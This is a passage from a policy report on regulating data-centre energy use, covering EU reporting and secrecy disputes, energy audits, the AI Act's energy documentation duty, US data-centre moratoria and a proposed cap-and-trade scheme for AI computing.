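|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 456 | 335 | 73% |
| France | 264 | 133 | 50% |
| Netherlands | 192 | 85 | 44% |
| Spain | 165 | 42 | 25% |
| Ireland | 123 | 18 | 15% |
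| Sweden | 103 | 7 | 7% |
| Whole EU | 2,199 | 770 | 35% |

The 35 per cent is not a true compliance rate, because the estimated total includes sites too small to be required to report. Of the 770 that reported, only 608 gave a capacity above 500 kilowatts. Nobody can calculate the true rate, because no member state could provide a full list of its data centres. Germany did best, perhaps because it had its own reporting law with a lower threshold of 300 kilowatts. Six countries supplied no usable figures. The Green Web Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns for a fossil-free internet, writes in *What we’ve learned about the sustainability of data centres in Europe* that it knows of no consequences for operators who ignored the requirement.

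The reported figures were often wrong. The European Commission's assessors judged the data from about 77 per cent of the reporting sites reliable. The average site reported 17 megawatts of installed computing equipment but drew an average of only 2.3 megawatts over the year. Half the sites reported less than 1.3 megawatts of equipment, so a few operators probably inflated the average by entering their capacity in the wrong unit. Together the reports cover about 15 TWh, less than a quarter of the 68 TWh that the Commission estimates European data centres used in 2024.

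Even so, the reports made it possible to check some claims for the first time. The Green Web Foundation notes that large providers had described Europe's small data centres as extremely wasteful, with PUEs well above 2 or 3. In the reported data, the smallest sites had an average PUE only about 40 per cent higher than the largest, and larger sites generally used more water per unit of computing energy. About 70 per cent of the renewable power that operators claimed was backed by annual certificates, and less than half a per cent was generated on their own sites. These comparisons could still mislead, because the operators that chose to report may run better data centres than those that didn't.

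The second round, which covered 2024, had similar problems. *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (Uptime Institute, 2026) concludes that worries about confidentiality compromised it. Uptime Institute (2025) found that 27 per cent of facilities in the Dutch data, with 48 per cent of the reported space, had left out the energy figures needed to calculate PUE. *Most major Dutch data centres keep energy usage secret* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the Dutch government's list has only 104 sites, while the industry association counts 186 commercial data centres of reportable size. Neither number includes all the server rooms that banks and hospitals run for themselves.

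### The fight over secrecy

The EU regulation requires officials to keep each site's figures confidential and publish only national and EU-wide totals. *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) reports that Microsoft and DIGITALEUROPE, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, lobbied successfully for this clause. In May 2026, 35 members of the European Parliament called the clause unlawful and asked the Commission to drop it (Joyner and Schmidt, 2026, *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint*).

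Journalists have also challenged the clause. For Lighthouse Reports' *Data Centre Silence* (2026), they requested the figures in all 27 member states, and most requests failed. Some governments replied that they had no data, and others cited commercial confidentiality. The group then filed a complaint under the Aarhus Convention, a treaty that guarantees public access to environmental information. Lighthouse Reports' *Why we made a legal filing to the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee* (2026) argues that the new A-to-G label does not solve the problem because it grades ratios. A site with an A for energy could still be the largest user of electricity in its region, and its neighbours could not tell from the grade.

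Data-centre companies treat the figures as trade secrets, with some justification. If one company occupies a whole building, the building's electricity use could show a competitor how much computing capacity the company has installed. Publishing the figures may also make companies less willing to report. The Netherlands passed a law to release its data and posted all the forms from 2024. Uptime Institute reports that several large cloud companies have since refused to submit data and have told their landlords not to report any building where they are the only tenant. If a government publishes all the data but doesn't penalise companies that fail to report, it may end up with less information than before.

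That is a strong reason to add penalties, but a weaker one for secrecy, since much of the evidence that reporting reduces emissions comes from cases where outsiders could see the results:

- **British companies.** From 2013 the United Kingdom made listed companies disclose their greenhouse-gas emissions. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) compared them with similar companies elsewhere in Europe and found that their emissions fell by about 8 per cent more, with no significant loss of profit margin.
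- **American power plants.** Since 2010, plants that emit more than 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year have had to report, and the government publishes the figures. Yang, Muller and Liang (2021), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions*, found that these plants cut their emission rates by 7 per cent.
- **American offices.** *Can Benchmarking and Disclosure Laws Provide Incentives for Energy Efficiency Improvements in Buildings?* (Palmer and Walls, 2015) found that disclosure laws in four cities reduced utility spending by about 3 per cent.

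Some of these gains are smaller than they look. The British study measured emissions at sites covered by the EU's carbon market, so the waterbed effect may have cancelled part of the cut. Yang, Muller and Liang also found that companies owning both reporting and non-reporting plants shifted emissions to the plants that didn't have to report.

The Dutch experience suggests a compromise in which governments could publish each site's yearly electricity and water use but keep details of its servers confidential. Gore-Langton reports that the published Dutch data revealed that Microsoft's largest site in the country uses 1 per cent of national electricity, which matters a great deal to residents and grid planners.

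### Do audits save energy?

The 2023 version of the EU's Energy Efficiency Directive bases audit requirements on how much energy a company uses. A company that averages more than 10 terajoules a year (about 2,800 megawatt-hours, or a steady demand of about 320 kilowatts) needs an audit every four years. Above 85 terajoules (about 23,600 megawatt-hours, or a steady 2.7 megawatts), it must instead run an energy management system, a permanent procedure for measuring its energy use, setting targets and checking progress.

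The earlier version of the directive exempted small and medium-sized businesses, however much energy they used. A cryptocurrency mine with ten employees was therefore exempt, although the rules applied to an insurance company with a few large offices. The new test counts a company's total energy consumption across all its sites. This suits data centres much better because they employ few people for the energy they use, and an operator can't avoid the rules by spreading its servers over several small buildings.

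The directive also makes companies draw up a plan based on the auditor's recommendations and publish the share they carry out, unless that would reveal business secrets. It does not force them to carry out the plan. The first audits under the new test were due by 11 October 2026, so it is too early to measure their effect, but older programmes give some idea of what to expect.

Anderson and Newell studied a US government programme that sent university teams to audit small and medium-sized factories free of charge (*Information programs for technology adoption*, 2004). The factories adopted about half of the teams' recommendations. They typically wanted an investment to pay for itself within one or two years. The cooling upgrade in the earlier example would often fail that test because it takes more than three years to pay for itself.

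An adoption rate can exaggerate an audit's effect, because some companies would have made the same improvements anyway. *The German energy audit program for firms* (Fleiter, Gruber and colleagues, 2012) tried to correct for this when evaluating a scheme that gave small companies grants for audits. It estimated that each company carried out 1.7 to 2.9 measures it would otherwise have skipped, at a cost to the government of only €1.80 to €4.10 per tonne of carbon dioxide avoided. But the estimate relies partly on companies' own accounts of what they would have done, which nobody can verify.

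The best evidence on compulsory audits comes from New York City. Its law requires large buildings to have an energy audit every ten years, and the last digit of a building's tax block number determines the year. That digit has nothing to do with how efficient the building is, so buildings with early and late deadlines should be similar. Kontokosta, Spiegel-Feld and Papadopoulos (2020), in *The impact of mandatory energy audits on building energy use*, used records from about 4,000 buildings and found that audits reduced energy use by 4.9 per cent in offices and 2.5 per cent in blocks of flats. They considered this far too little to meet the city's climate goals.

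A randomised experiment in India had a less encouraging result. Ryan (2018), in *Energy Productivity and Energy Demand*, offered energy consulting to some factories and not others. Those that received it became more productive but ran for longer hours, and they used about 10 per cent more electricity than the comparison group. The estimate is imprecise enough that the true effect could be zero, but it does not support the idea that advice reliably cuts total energy use.

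None of these studies covers data centres. An auditor might find larger savings in a neglected corporate server room than in a typical office, and smaller ones at a new site whose owner already employs energy engineers. A saving of around 5 per cent is a reasonable guess for an ordinary site, well below the 25 per cent that cutting PUE from 1.6 to 1.2 would save.

### Documenting a model's energy use

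The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, to document the models' "known or estimated energy consumption". A developer that doesn't know the figure can estimate it from the amount of computing it used.

Even a very small developer could usually make the estimate in an afternoon. Suppose a company trains a model for 30 days on 1,000 chips, and each chip, with its share of the server, draws 1 kilowatt. The servers use 720 megawatt-hours. At a PUE of 1.2, the total is 864 megawatt-hours, including cooling and other data center overhead. A company that rents its chips can find the number of chips and hours on its invoice, and only needs to ask the cloud provider for the power draw and the PUE.

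However, the form in the EU's code of practice for these models covers energy use only for training. For inference, it covers only the amount of computation in a benchmark test. In the report's first example, a billion short answers used 360 megawatt-hours. If the hypothetical model gave that many answers each month, inference would use more energy than training had in less than three months, and most of the energy the model ever used would go unrecorded.

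The duty has two other gaps. Developers must give their documentation to the AI Office or national authorities on request, but they don't have to publish the energy figures, so customers still can't compare models' energy use. The Act also exempts free, open-source models unless they pose a "systemic risk", which it presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A smaller open model can therefore run on thousands of companies' servers even if no one has documented its energy use.

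The legal scholar Philipp Hacker argues in *Sustainable AI Regulation* (2024) that transparency alone is not enough. Among other measures, he proposes a sustainability impact assessment, like those EU privacy law requires before a company processes sensitive personal data on a large scale. Before building a system, a developer would estimate the environmental impact of different designs and choose a less harmful one if it worked about as well. Hacker would extend this requirement beyond the systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, because a system's carbon footprint has little to do with its legal risk class. A video generator may fall outside that class yet use far more power than a tool that screens job applicants, which the Act treats as high-risk.

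An assessment at the design stage could influence decisions that are hard to reverse, such as the size of a model. But it depends on a forecast of how many people will use the model, and developers often get that badly wrong. A regulator would also struggle to challenge a developer who insists that only the larger model is good enough. The assessment would work best if the developer later had to compare the energy use it forecast with the energy the model used.

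### What the EU's simplification drive changed

Since 2025 the EU has been cutting back its reporting rules to help European companies compete. The deepest cut is to company-wide sustainability reports, which include energy use. In December 2025, negotiators agreed to require these reports only from companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover. Because there is no threshold for energy use, an AI developer with a few hundred employees is exempt however large its electricity bill.

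The reporting duty for data centres remains in place. The July 2026 draft of the rating scheme kept the 500-kilowatt threshold and let smaller sites, and those planned or under construction, join voluntarily, according to Linklaters. It would also require the Commission to consider, by the end of 2028, whether independent auditors should check some of the reported data, which nobody outside the companies routinely checks now. In Germany, by contrast, the cabinet's bill would raise the national size threshold.

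The Commission's "digital omnibus" proposal of November 2025 would delay the rules for high-risk AI systems and extend some of the relief for small businesses to somewhat larger ones. It would not remove energy use from the documentation required for general-purpose models.

### Why a fixed cost hits small sites hardest

Audits cost small sites more relative to their size, because much of the work (travel, interviews, checking meters, writing the report) is the same everywhere. Suppose an audit costs $30,000 at a small site and $300,000 at a huge one, power costs $100 a megawatt-hour, and each audit leads to a 5 per cent saving.

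| Steady demand | Yearly electricity bill | Cost of audit | Audit as share of bill | Time for savings to cover the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 kW | $87,600 | $30,000 | 34% | 6.8 years |
| 500 kW | $438,000 | $30,000 | 7% | 1.4 years |
| 100 MW | $87.6 million | $300,000 | 0.3% | 25 days |

The last column leaves out the cost of the improvements. If the audit recurs every four years, the smallest site loses money on it even if the improvements are free, while the largest recovers the audit's cost within a month. But large new sites tend to be the best run, so the 5 per cent may be harder to find there. Many of the sites with the most waste per unit of computing are also those where an audit is hardest to justify.

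The EU's audit threshold avoids the worst of this burden. A company just above it would spend about $278,000 a year on electricity at the same price, so a $30,000 audit would equal 11 per cent of one year's bill, or less than 3 per cent of each year's bill if spread over four years. The Clean Cloud Act, with its 100-kilowatt threshold, would cover much smaller electricity users, although it does not require audits.

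### Do small firms really bear the most?

The arithmetic holds if every company faces the same duty, but regulators often exempt small companies or inspect them less, so studies of actual costs disagree. In *The Impact of Regulatory Costs on Small Firms*, Crain and Crain (2010) estimated that environmental rules cost American firms with fewer than 20 employees more than four times as much per employee as they cost firms with 500 or more. Politicians often cited the study, which was written for the US Small Business Administration, but critics attacked its methods, especially how it estimated the total cost of regulation.

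In *Do environmental regulations disproportionately affect small businesses?*, Becker, Pasurka and Shadbegian (2013) used a government survey of factories' spending on pollution control and found the opposite, that larger plants spent more per unit of output. They think exemptions and lighter enforcement for small plants outweighed the advantages of size.

In *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023) estimated how much of the wage bill pays for compliance with regulation in general, using records of the jobs in each workplace and the tasks each job involves. The average was 1.34 per cent. The share was highest in workplaces with about 500 employees and lower in both smaller and larger ones, probably because many rules don't apply to the smallest firms, while the largest can spread fixed costs over more work. If the same pattern holds for energy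 rules, the burden will be heaviest for companies just large enough to lose their exemption.

Europe's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, is the usual example of a rule that helped big technology companies. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked the outside suppliers, such as advertising and analytics companies, that more than 27,000 websites used. In the week after enforcement began in 2018, the websites used 15 per cent fewer suppliers. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than Google or Facebook, and market concentration rose by 17 per cent. Most of the change had disappeared by the end of that year, except in advertising. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) found longer-lasting harm. The number of new apps entering Google's store fell by about half.

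These results are a good reason for caution about broad rules that make customers wary of unknown suppliers. They are less relevant to energy reporting, which applies only above a size threshold and doesn't put a website at risk of a fine for choosing the wrong supplier.

Cost estimates for the AI Act are even less relevant, though opponents of regulation often cite them. In *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021), the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank affiliated with ITIF, put the total at €31 billion over five years. It also warned that a small business with a high-risk system could pay up to €400,000. That figure combines two numbers from a study for the Commission: up to €330,000 to set up a quality management system and about €71,000 a year to maintain it.

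Researchers at the Centre for European Policy Studies, which had led the Commission's study, objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (Laurer, Renda and Yeung, 2021) that the costs apply only to high-risk systems and that many companies already have a quality management system. Both sides were discussing a draft written before the EU added its rules for general-purpose models. Neither estimate includes the cost of documenting a model's energy use. The 1,000-chip example suggests that this cost should be tiny in comparison.

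### Lighter rules for small sites, and what they cost

Exempting small sites is the simplest way to spare them, and may leave only modest emissions unreported. In the EU's first reporting round, 101 sites reported between 100 and 500 kilowatts of equipment. Even if each had run 500 kilowatts at full power all year, at a PUE of 1.6, together they would have used about 0.7 TWh, under 5 per cent of all the energy reported. The true share for small sites across Europe is probably higher, because most sites of this size did not have to report.

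A threshold also gives companies a reason to stay just below it, which economists call bunching. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, showed that unusually many French firms stop growing at 49 employees, because several labour laws apply from 50. A data-centre operator could do the same by installing 490 kilowatts of equipment, or by presenting one site as two. The European Commission's rules make this harder by treating a group of buildings that form one data centre as a single site. But they also allow a campus to contain several data centres that report separately, so an operator might still benefit from choosing carefully where one data centre ends and the next begins.

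A reporting duty that grows with a site's size would reduce the incentive to stay just below a threshold. The smallest sites might submit only a yearly meter reading, which their electricity supplier already has, while larger ones would add PUE, water and server data. Software can do much of this work. Operators' computers can send figures directly to the EU database through a common interface, and the assessors of the first round were preparing automatic checks to warn operators about implausible entries. Such checks could have caught many of the figures entered in the wrong units. They would not catch false but plausible figures, and operators without proper meters would still have to buy meters.

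Small companies can also share the cost of an audit. If ten similar 100-kilowatt sites paid $60,000 for one auditor to inspect them all, each would pay $6,000, or about 7 per cent of its yearly electricity bill. Governments can pay instead, as they did in the American and German programmes. Shared audits save money by treating sites as alike, so they may miss problems specific to one building. Free audits may attract companies that never intended to change anything.

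### Who should do the reporting?

Most small AI companies never face these thresholds because they rent their computing. EU law requires the data centre's operator, not its customers, to report. If a 100-megawatt cloud site spent $300,000 on an audit and passed the whole cost on evenly, a start-up using 100 kilowatts would pay $300, compared with $30,000 to audit a 100-kilowatt server room of its own.

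A small AI company is more likely to encounter the AI Act's documentation duty, which applies to the developer wherever the computing takes place. Most start-ups avoid this duty too. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that adapts another developer's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model with a modest amount of extra data, rarely needs nearly that much.

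Site reporting is hardest in colocation buildings, where tenants own the servers. The European Commission suggested that landlords collect figures from tenants anonymously. It also let landlords give partial server data for the first two rounds if they estimated how much of the floor space the data covered, but that allowance has now ended.

Many of those tenants are large. *EU's data centre expansion will fast-track profits and power*, by SOMO, a Dutch research group that investigates multinational companies, describes Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft as the biggest customers of Europe's colocation landlords. A tenant with more than 500 kilowatts of its own servers could reasonably report on them itself, as Uptime Institute recommends, and leave the landlord to report on the cooling and the building. Smaller tenants could rely on the landlord's meters. The companies that told their landlords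 to withhold data could then no longer use their leases to avoid reporting, and they can easily afford the cost of the paperwork.

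## The case for moratoria, bans and caps on computing

A company can report its energy use, earn a top efficiency rating and pay a carbon charge, and still build more data centres. Moratoria, bans and caps limit that growth directly. A moratorium stops construction for a time, a ban stops it indefinitely, and a cap limits the total power or computing that companies may use.

### Growth as the problem

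Writing for the Climate and Community Institute, a progressive American think tank, Yau, Haugen and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI First* for a national pause on building data centres. They note that local campaigns helped block or stall 48 projects worth $156 billion in 2025, but say these victories are "largely limited to constraining where—not whether—data centers get built". They want a public planning authority to decide how many data centres the country needs, and a moratorium to give it time to do so.

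Other policies would still allow a lot of growth. Even with strict PUE limits, European data centres could use more electricity than they do now, and a typical carbon price would only slow the rise in emissions.

Supporters also point to harms that a carbon price doesn't cover. The AI Now Institute's *The Problem of Data Centers* lists noise, water use, diesel fumes from backup generators and higher household bills. It cites an estimate that air pollution from American data centres could cause 1,300 early deaths a year by 2030. The estimate is plausible, since Muller's estimate of local damage in 2025 implies about 460 deaths.

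Their third argument is that a pause gives governments time to decide carefully. Gas plants run for decades, so a hasty decision to build one is hard to undo. The economist Alessio Terzi opposes outright bans, but notes that a company can build a data centre in as little as a year, while a renewable power plant can take up to five. In *Data Center Moratorium Executive Order Response*, New York state assembly member Anna Kelles says the state should study the combined effect of many large sites before it issues more permits.

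The value of a pause depends on the research, rule-writing or grid-building that governments do during it. Suppose a data centre and its gas plant would be worth $1 billion to society if their grid costs and pollution turn out low, and would do $800 million of net harm if they turn out high. If the two cases are equally likely, building now has an expected value of $100 million. Suppose also that a year's delay shrinks either outcome by a tenth. If a study during that year shows which case holds, the state can refuse the harmful project, and waiting has an expected value of $450 million. If the study shows nothing and the company builds anyway, waiting reduces the expected value to $90 million.

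### How much of the growth in pollution comes from scale

The best quantitative support for limiting growth comes from *The Environmental Costs and Geography of U.S. Data Center Expansion* (Hernandez-Cortes, Meng and Weber, 2026). The economists used a commercial database of 5,105 American data-centre campuses, including some announced but not built, compiled from permits, utility filings, company statements and satellite images. The database gives the power needs of only about half the sites, so they filled in the rest with averages.

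Companies plan to open 65 data centres a month from 2026 to 2030, up from an average of seven a month between 2010 and 2025. The sites are also getting larger, with average capacity rising from 21 megawatts for those that opened between 2010 and 2023 to around 100 megawatts for those opening from 2024 to 2030.

Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues then split the projected growth in pollution into a scale effect, from using more electricity, and a composition effect, from building in regions with dirtier or cleaner power. They multiplied each site's electricity use by its region's marginal emissions, held at 2023 levels.

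A simplified example shows how the split works. Suppose data centres use 100 TWh, half in a region that emits 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour and half in one that emits 0.6. They cause 50 million tonnes of emissions. Later they use 200 TWh, 55 per cent of it in the dirtier region, and emissions reach 102 million tonnes. Of the 52 million tonnes of growth, the extra electricity accounts for 50.5 million and the shift between regions for 1.5 million, or about 3 per cent.

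The real result is almost the same, with scale accounting for about 97 per cent of the growth in both carbon dioxide and local air-pollution damage from 2024 to 2030, and location for about 3 per cent. Between 2010 and 2025, changes in location slightly reduced pollution.

Many of the announced sites will never open. If all of them did, American data centres would use 2,086 TWh in 2030, nearly half of what the country now generates and more than three times a McKinsey forecast. Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues treat this as an upper limit. They argue that the 97 per cent result should still roughly hold if the sites that get built are spread across the country like the announced ones. They also report that emissions would rise 61-fold from 2024, which is hard to reconcile with their own estimate that electricity use would rise only about ninefold from 2025 to 2030.

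The finding supports limits on emissions as much as limits on computing. If power plants in both regions of the example halved their emissions per megawatt-hour, data centres would cause 51 million tonnes of emissions in the later year, about the same as at the start, while using twice the electricity. The study could not detect such an effect because it held each region's emissions per megawatt-hour constant.

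Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues also conclude that steering data centres to cleaner regions would achieve little, but their calculation doesn't show this because it measures only the location changes that companies plan, and a policy could cause larger ones. In the example, moving all the computing to the cleaner region would cut emissions from 102 to 80 million tonnes. The study's figures per megawatt-hour for American regions range from 0.41 to 0.67 tons of carbon dioxide and from about $4 to $17 of local air-pollution damage.

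The planned sites are also more rural, in areas with about a quarter of the population density of those where data centres opened between 2010 and 2023. These areas are not especially poor, but Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues think small communities may lack the lawyers and planners to negotiate with large companies. That is a good reason for a state to write rules on their behalf, and perhaps to pause construction until it has.

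### Moratoria in the United States

Most American limits are local. More than 500 local governments have passed data-centre ordinances or moratoria, according to *6 Policy Levers Local Governments Can Use* (Shaver, 2026), although many of these measures regulate construction without stopping it.

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Ohio had 21 of them. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that Granville, Piqua and three other Ohio communities banned all data centres, while four banned those that use more than 25 megawatts. Some votes elsewhere were only advisory, and a measure in Wisconsin requires voters to approve any development that costs more than $450 million. The industry's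 one success was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects.

New York has the first statewide moratorium. On 14 July 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed an order that pauses, for up to a year, state environmental permits for data centres of 50 megawatts or more (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order*, 2026). Hochul said that "progress shouldn't arrive with a higher utility bill" (King, *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium*, 2026). In May, projects seeking nearly 12 gigawatts were waiting to connect to the state's grid, and more than 8 gigawatts had joined the queue in 2025.

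DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) explains that the state must use the pause to study energy, water, air quality and noise, and to consider making data centres pay for grid upgrades. The order does not cover local permits. In June, the legislature passed a stricter bill that would set requirements for data centres of 1 megawatt or more, including renewable power for those of 5 megawatts or more. According to Dalban's *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far Enough* (2026), the bill was on its way to Hochul in early December.

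Other states may follow. By July, legislators in fourteen states had proposed restrictions, and Maine's legislature had passed a moratorium that the governor vetoed (Data Center Watch, 2026, *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*). The next governors of Maine and Georgia both support a pause, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026).

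In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a national moratorium on new AI data centres. Their concerns go well beyond energy. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sanders' office, describes the bill as a pause in AI development "to ensure the safety of humanity". The pause has no end date and would last until Congress passed a comprehensive AI law that "expressly terminates the moratorium", according to the bill text quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. If Congress deadlocked, the pause could become a permanent ban.

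The bill had little chance of passing when it appeared in March, and like the Clean Cloud Act it will lapse with this Congress. But support has grown since the elections. Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026) reports that leading House Democrats called for a national moratorium in November. Republican senator Josh Hawley also called for one, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026).

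### Limits on grid connections

Elsewhere, governments and grid operators have often limited data centres by refusing to connect them. In Ireland, where data centres use more than a fifth of metered electricity, the regulator told grid companies in 2021 to favour applicants outside congested areas and those with their own generators. New connections around Dublin almost stopped. A policy from December 2025 reopened the grid to data centres that provide enough generation or storage to match their demand. After a transition period, they must also cover 80 per cent of their yearly use with new Irish renewable power. The generation and storage requirement helps to prevent blackouts, but without the renewable requirement it would mostly encourage gas plants.

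In 2019, Amsterdam and neighbouring Haarlemmermeer stopped approving data centres for a year. Amsterdam then allowed growth only in certain districts and within a limit on total power. Singapore paused new projects from 2019 to 2022, which pushed some into neighbouring countries. In 2023 it chose four proposals, totalling about 80 megawatts, from more than twenty. It judged them partly on efficiency and on what they would add to the economy.

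Singapore's method has an advantage over a simple queue because the government can compare projects before it hands out scarce power. But officials then have to judge what each project is worth, which supporters of a carbon price think officials cannot do.

### Bans on a method of computing

Cryptocurrency is the clearest example of a ban on one kind of computing. Bitcoin relies on "proof of work", in which computers compete to solve puzzles whose only purpose is to secure the currency. In 2022 New York imposed a two-year moratorium on permits for fossil-fuel power plants that powered proof-of-work mines on site. Mines that bought power from the grid could continue. China had banned all mining in 2021, but much of it moved abroad.

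A ban on a method works best when another method can do the same job. Ethereum, a large cryptocurrency, abandoned proof of work in 2022 and cut its electricity use by more than 99 per cent. AI developers have no comparable replacement for the arithmetic that models require, so banning it would amount to banning AI.

### A tradable cap on computing

*AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes a more flexible limit on the power that large AI companies use for inference. It excludes training because Bornstein and Bedi think a cap on it would be "harsh, unrealistic, and detrimental to state-of-the-art research".

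Each company would receive free allowances every year:

**allowances = output × benchmark × assistance factor**

*Output* is the number of arithmetic operations the company performs. The *benchmark* is the power an efficient company would need per operation. The *assistance factor* is normally 1, but a regulator could raise it for companies that use clean power and lower it for those that use fossil fuels.

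Suppose a company's output is 100 units, the benchmark is 0.9 megawatts per unit and the factor is 1. The company receives 90 megawatts of allowances. If it needs 1 megawatt per unit, it must buy another 10. If it needs only 0.8, it can sell 10 or save them for later.

Bornstein and Bedi expect companies to do less computing and to do it more efficiently, while small, efficient firms earn money from their spare allowances. They support the first claim with a model in which more computing improves a company's AI, but by less and less. Without the scheme, a company performs

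**x = (k / a)^(1/(k+1))**

operations, where a is the cost of an operation and k describes how fast the gains shrink. With the scheme, a becomes a + b, where b is the price of the allowance for one operation. If k is 1 and the allowance costs as much as the operation itself, computing falls by 29 per cent.

But in the model, a company's allowances stay the same however much computing it does, whereas under the proposal's own formula they grow with output. A company at the benchmark needs one more allowance for an extra unit of computing and later receives one for free, so the scheme barely discourages the extra computing. This resembles the rebate in the Clean Cloud Act. If every company doubled its output while the benchmark fell by 30 per cent, the regulator would issue 40 per cent more allowances. To make the scheme a real cap, the regulator would have to fix the total number of allowances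 first and then reduce every company's share to fit.

### Capping computing or capping carbon

Even a firm cap on computing would cut carbon emissions unevenly. Suppose a regulator orders three 100-megawatt data centres to use 10 per cent less electricity, and each megawatt-hour of computing they give up would have been worth $50 more than it cost to run.

| Power plant that produces less | Carbon dioxide avoided per year | Cost per tonne avoided |
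|---|---|---|
| Coal | 81,000 tonnes | $54 |
| Gas | 35,000 tonnes | $125 |
| Wind farm that supplies only the data centre | none | no carbon benefit |

Each site loses $4.4 million of value, but the results are very different. A cap on carbon would let the operators keep computing if they found cleaner power, and would not affect the third site. Where a binding carbon cap already covers power plants, a cap on computing would not reduce total emissions, because of the waterbed effect.

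A cap on computing has two practical advantages. It limits the land and water that large sites use and the noise they make, and a regulator can use a meter to enforce a limit on power, without having to decide which power plant served which customer.

### The value of the computing

A moratorium stops valuable projects as well as worthless ones. If a company could pay for all the damage its electricity use does and still make a profit, blocking its data centre makes society poorer, unless the project does some other harm.

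Supporters reply that nobody makes the company pay. They also doubt that profits show what AI is worth, since governments subsidise the industry heavily. The AI Now Institute notes that the few states that have checked found they lose 52 to 70 cents of every dollar they spend on sales-tax exemptions for data centres. Both are good points, but they are more direct reasons to charge companies and end the tax breaks than to restrict computing. A short pause can help bring about those changes if companies accept new charges in exchange for permission to build.

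### Defining the banned activity

A regulator can't tell from an electricity meter whether a chip is answering a chatbot's users, forecasting the weather or rendering a film. An operator can also switch between these uses after a data center opens. Even within AI, training is hard to separate from inference. Developers often train models by having them generate answers and scoring the results, which uses much the same arithmetic as inference. Under Bornstein and Bedi's scheme, a company would have a reason to label as much of this work "training" as it could.

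New York avoids the problem by covering any large building full of servers, whether or not it runs AI. It exempts sites used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or research. MeriTalk SLG's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year* reports that quantum computing and biomedical research also qualify. An AI company could argue that a site for training experimental models is a research facility, and officials would have to decide whether it was.

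Here too, size limits encourage developers to build just below the threshold. A developer could build a 49-megawatt data centre in New York or a 24-megawatt one in the Ohio towns that allow it. The Netherlands restricts "hyperscale" sites, which it defines as covering more than 10 hectares and having a connection of at least 70 megawatts, so a dense site on 9 hectares is not restricted.

Laws often draw imperfect lines, and power capacity is a fairly good measure because grid companies already record it. But if the concern is electricity use, it is hard to explain why a moratorium should cover a 60-megawatt data centre but not an aluminium smelter of the same capacity.

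### Companies that already have permits

A moratorium protects companies that have already built data centers or have permission to build them. New York's order does not apply to projects whose applications the state had already judged complete, and the legislature's bill would exempt those already under construction. With fewer new competitors, the protected companies can charge more for computing. The owner of an inefficient old data center may benefit most, because its customers have fewer alternatives.

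Governments can recover some of this gain by auctioning a limited number of connections or taxing existing sites during the pause. New York's order also covers expansions, so incumbents can't use it to grow. Free allowances based on output would add to incumbents' gain, since the largest companies would receive the most.

### A site that runs on new clean power

Suppose a company wants to build a 100-megawatt data centre and pays for new wind farms, solar farms and batteries that supply it every hour of the year. The company would pay almost nothing under a carbon price. New York's order would still block the data centre, because the exemptions depend on a building's use, not its power source.

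Whether blocking a data centre reduces emissions depends on what limits the supply of clean power. If the limit is a lack of buyers, nobody builds the wind farms without the data centre, and the moratorium saves no carbon. But if transformers, electricians or places in the grid queue are scarce, the data centre takes clean power from someone else. Yau and colleagues make this second argument, saying that data centres are taking equipment and workers away from electrifying homes, transport and heavy industry.

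At worst, all the clean power the data centre uses would otherwise have replaced gas power, and the data centre indirectly causes about 350,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. If only a fifth of that power would have replaced gas, the data centre causes 70,000 tonnes. At $190 a tonne, those 70,000 tonnes do $13 million of damage a year, or about $15 per megawatt-hour. A charge could cover damage of that size without stopping the project, so the carbon case for blocking the site is strong only where the shortage is severe.

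The site would still have noisy fans, backup generators and perhaps heavy water use, which planning rules and water charges can address. People who want to slow AI for other reasons, as Sanders does, would oppose the site however clean its power was. For those concerned mainly with carbon, the obvious solution is to exempt data centres that pass tests like the Clean Cloud Act's by using new clean power generated in the same region and the same hour. The moratorium would then work as a clean-power requirement for new data centres, much like Ireland's.

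## Do efficiency gains raise total energy use?

People who want a moratorium complain that efficiency rules let data centres keep growing. A stronger claim is that efficiency causes the growth by making computing cheaper, which leads people to use more of it. If so, the EU's planned standards could raise the emissions the Commission wants to cut. Economists have argued about this for 160 years, mostly over coal, cars and household appliances. For AI, the answer depends heavily on what becomes more efficient, because a better cooling system and a better chip can have opposite effects on total energy use.

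### Coal, appliances and the Khazzoom–Brookes claim

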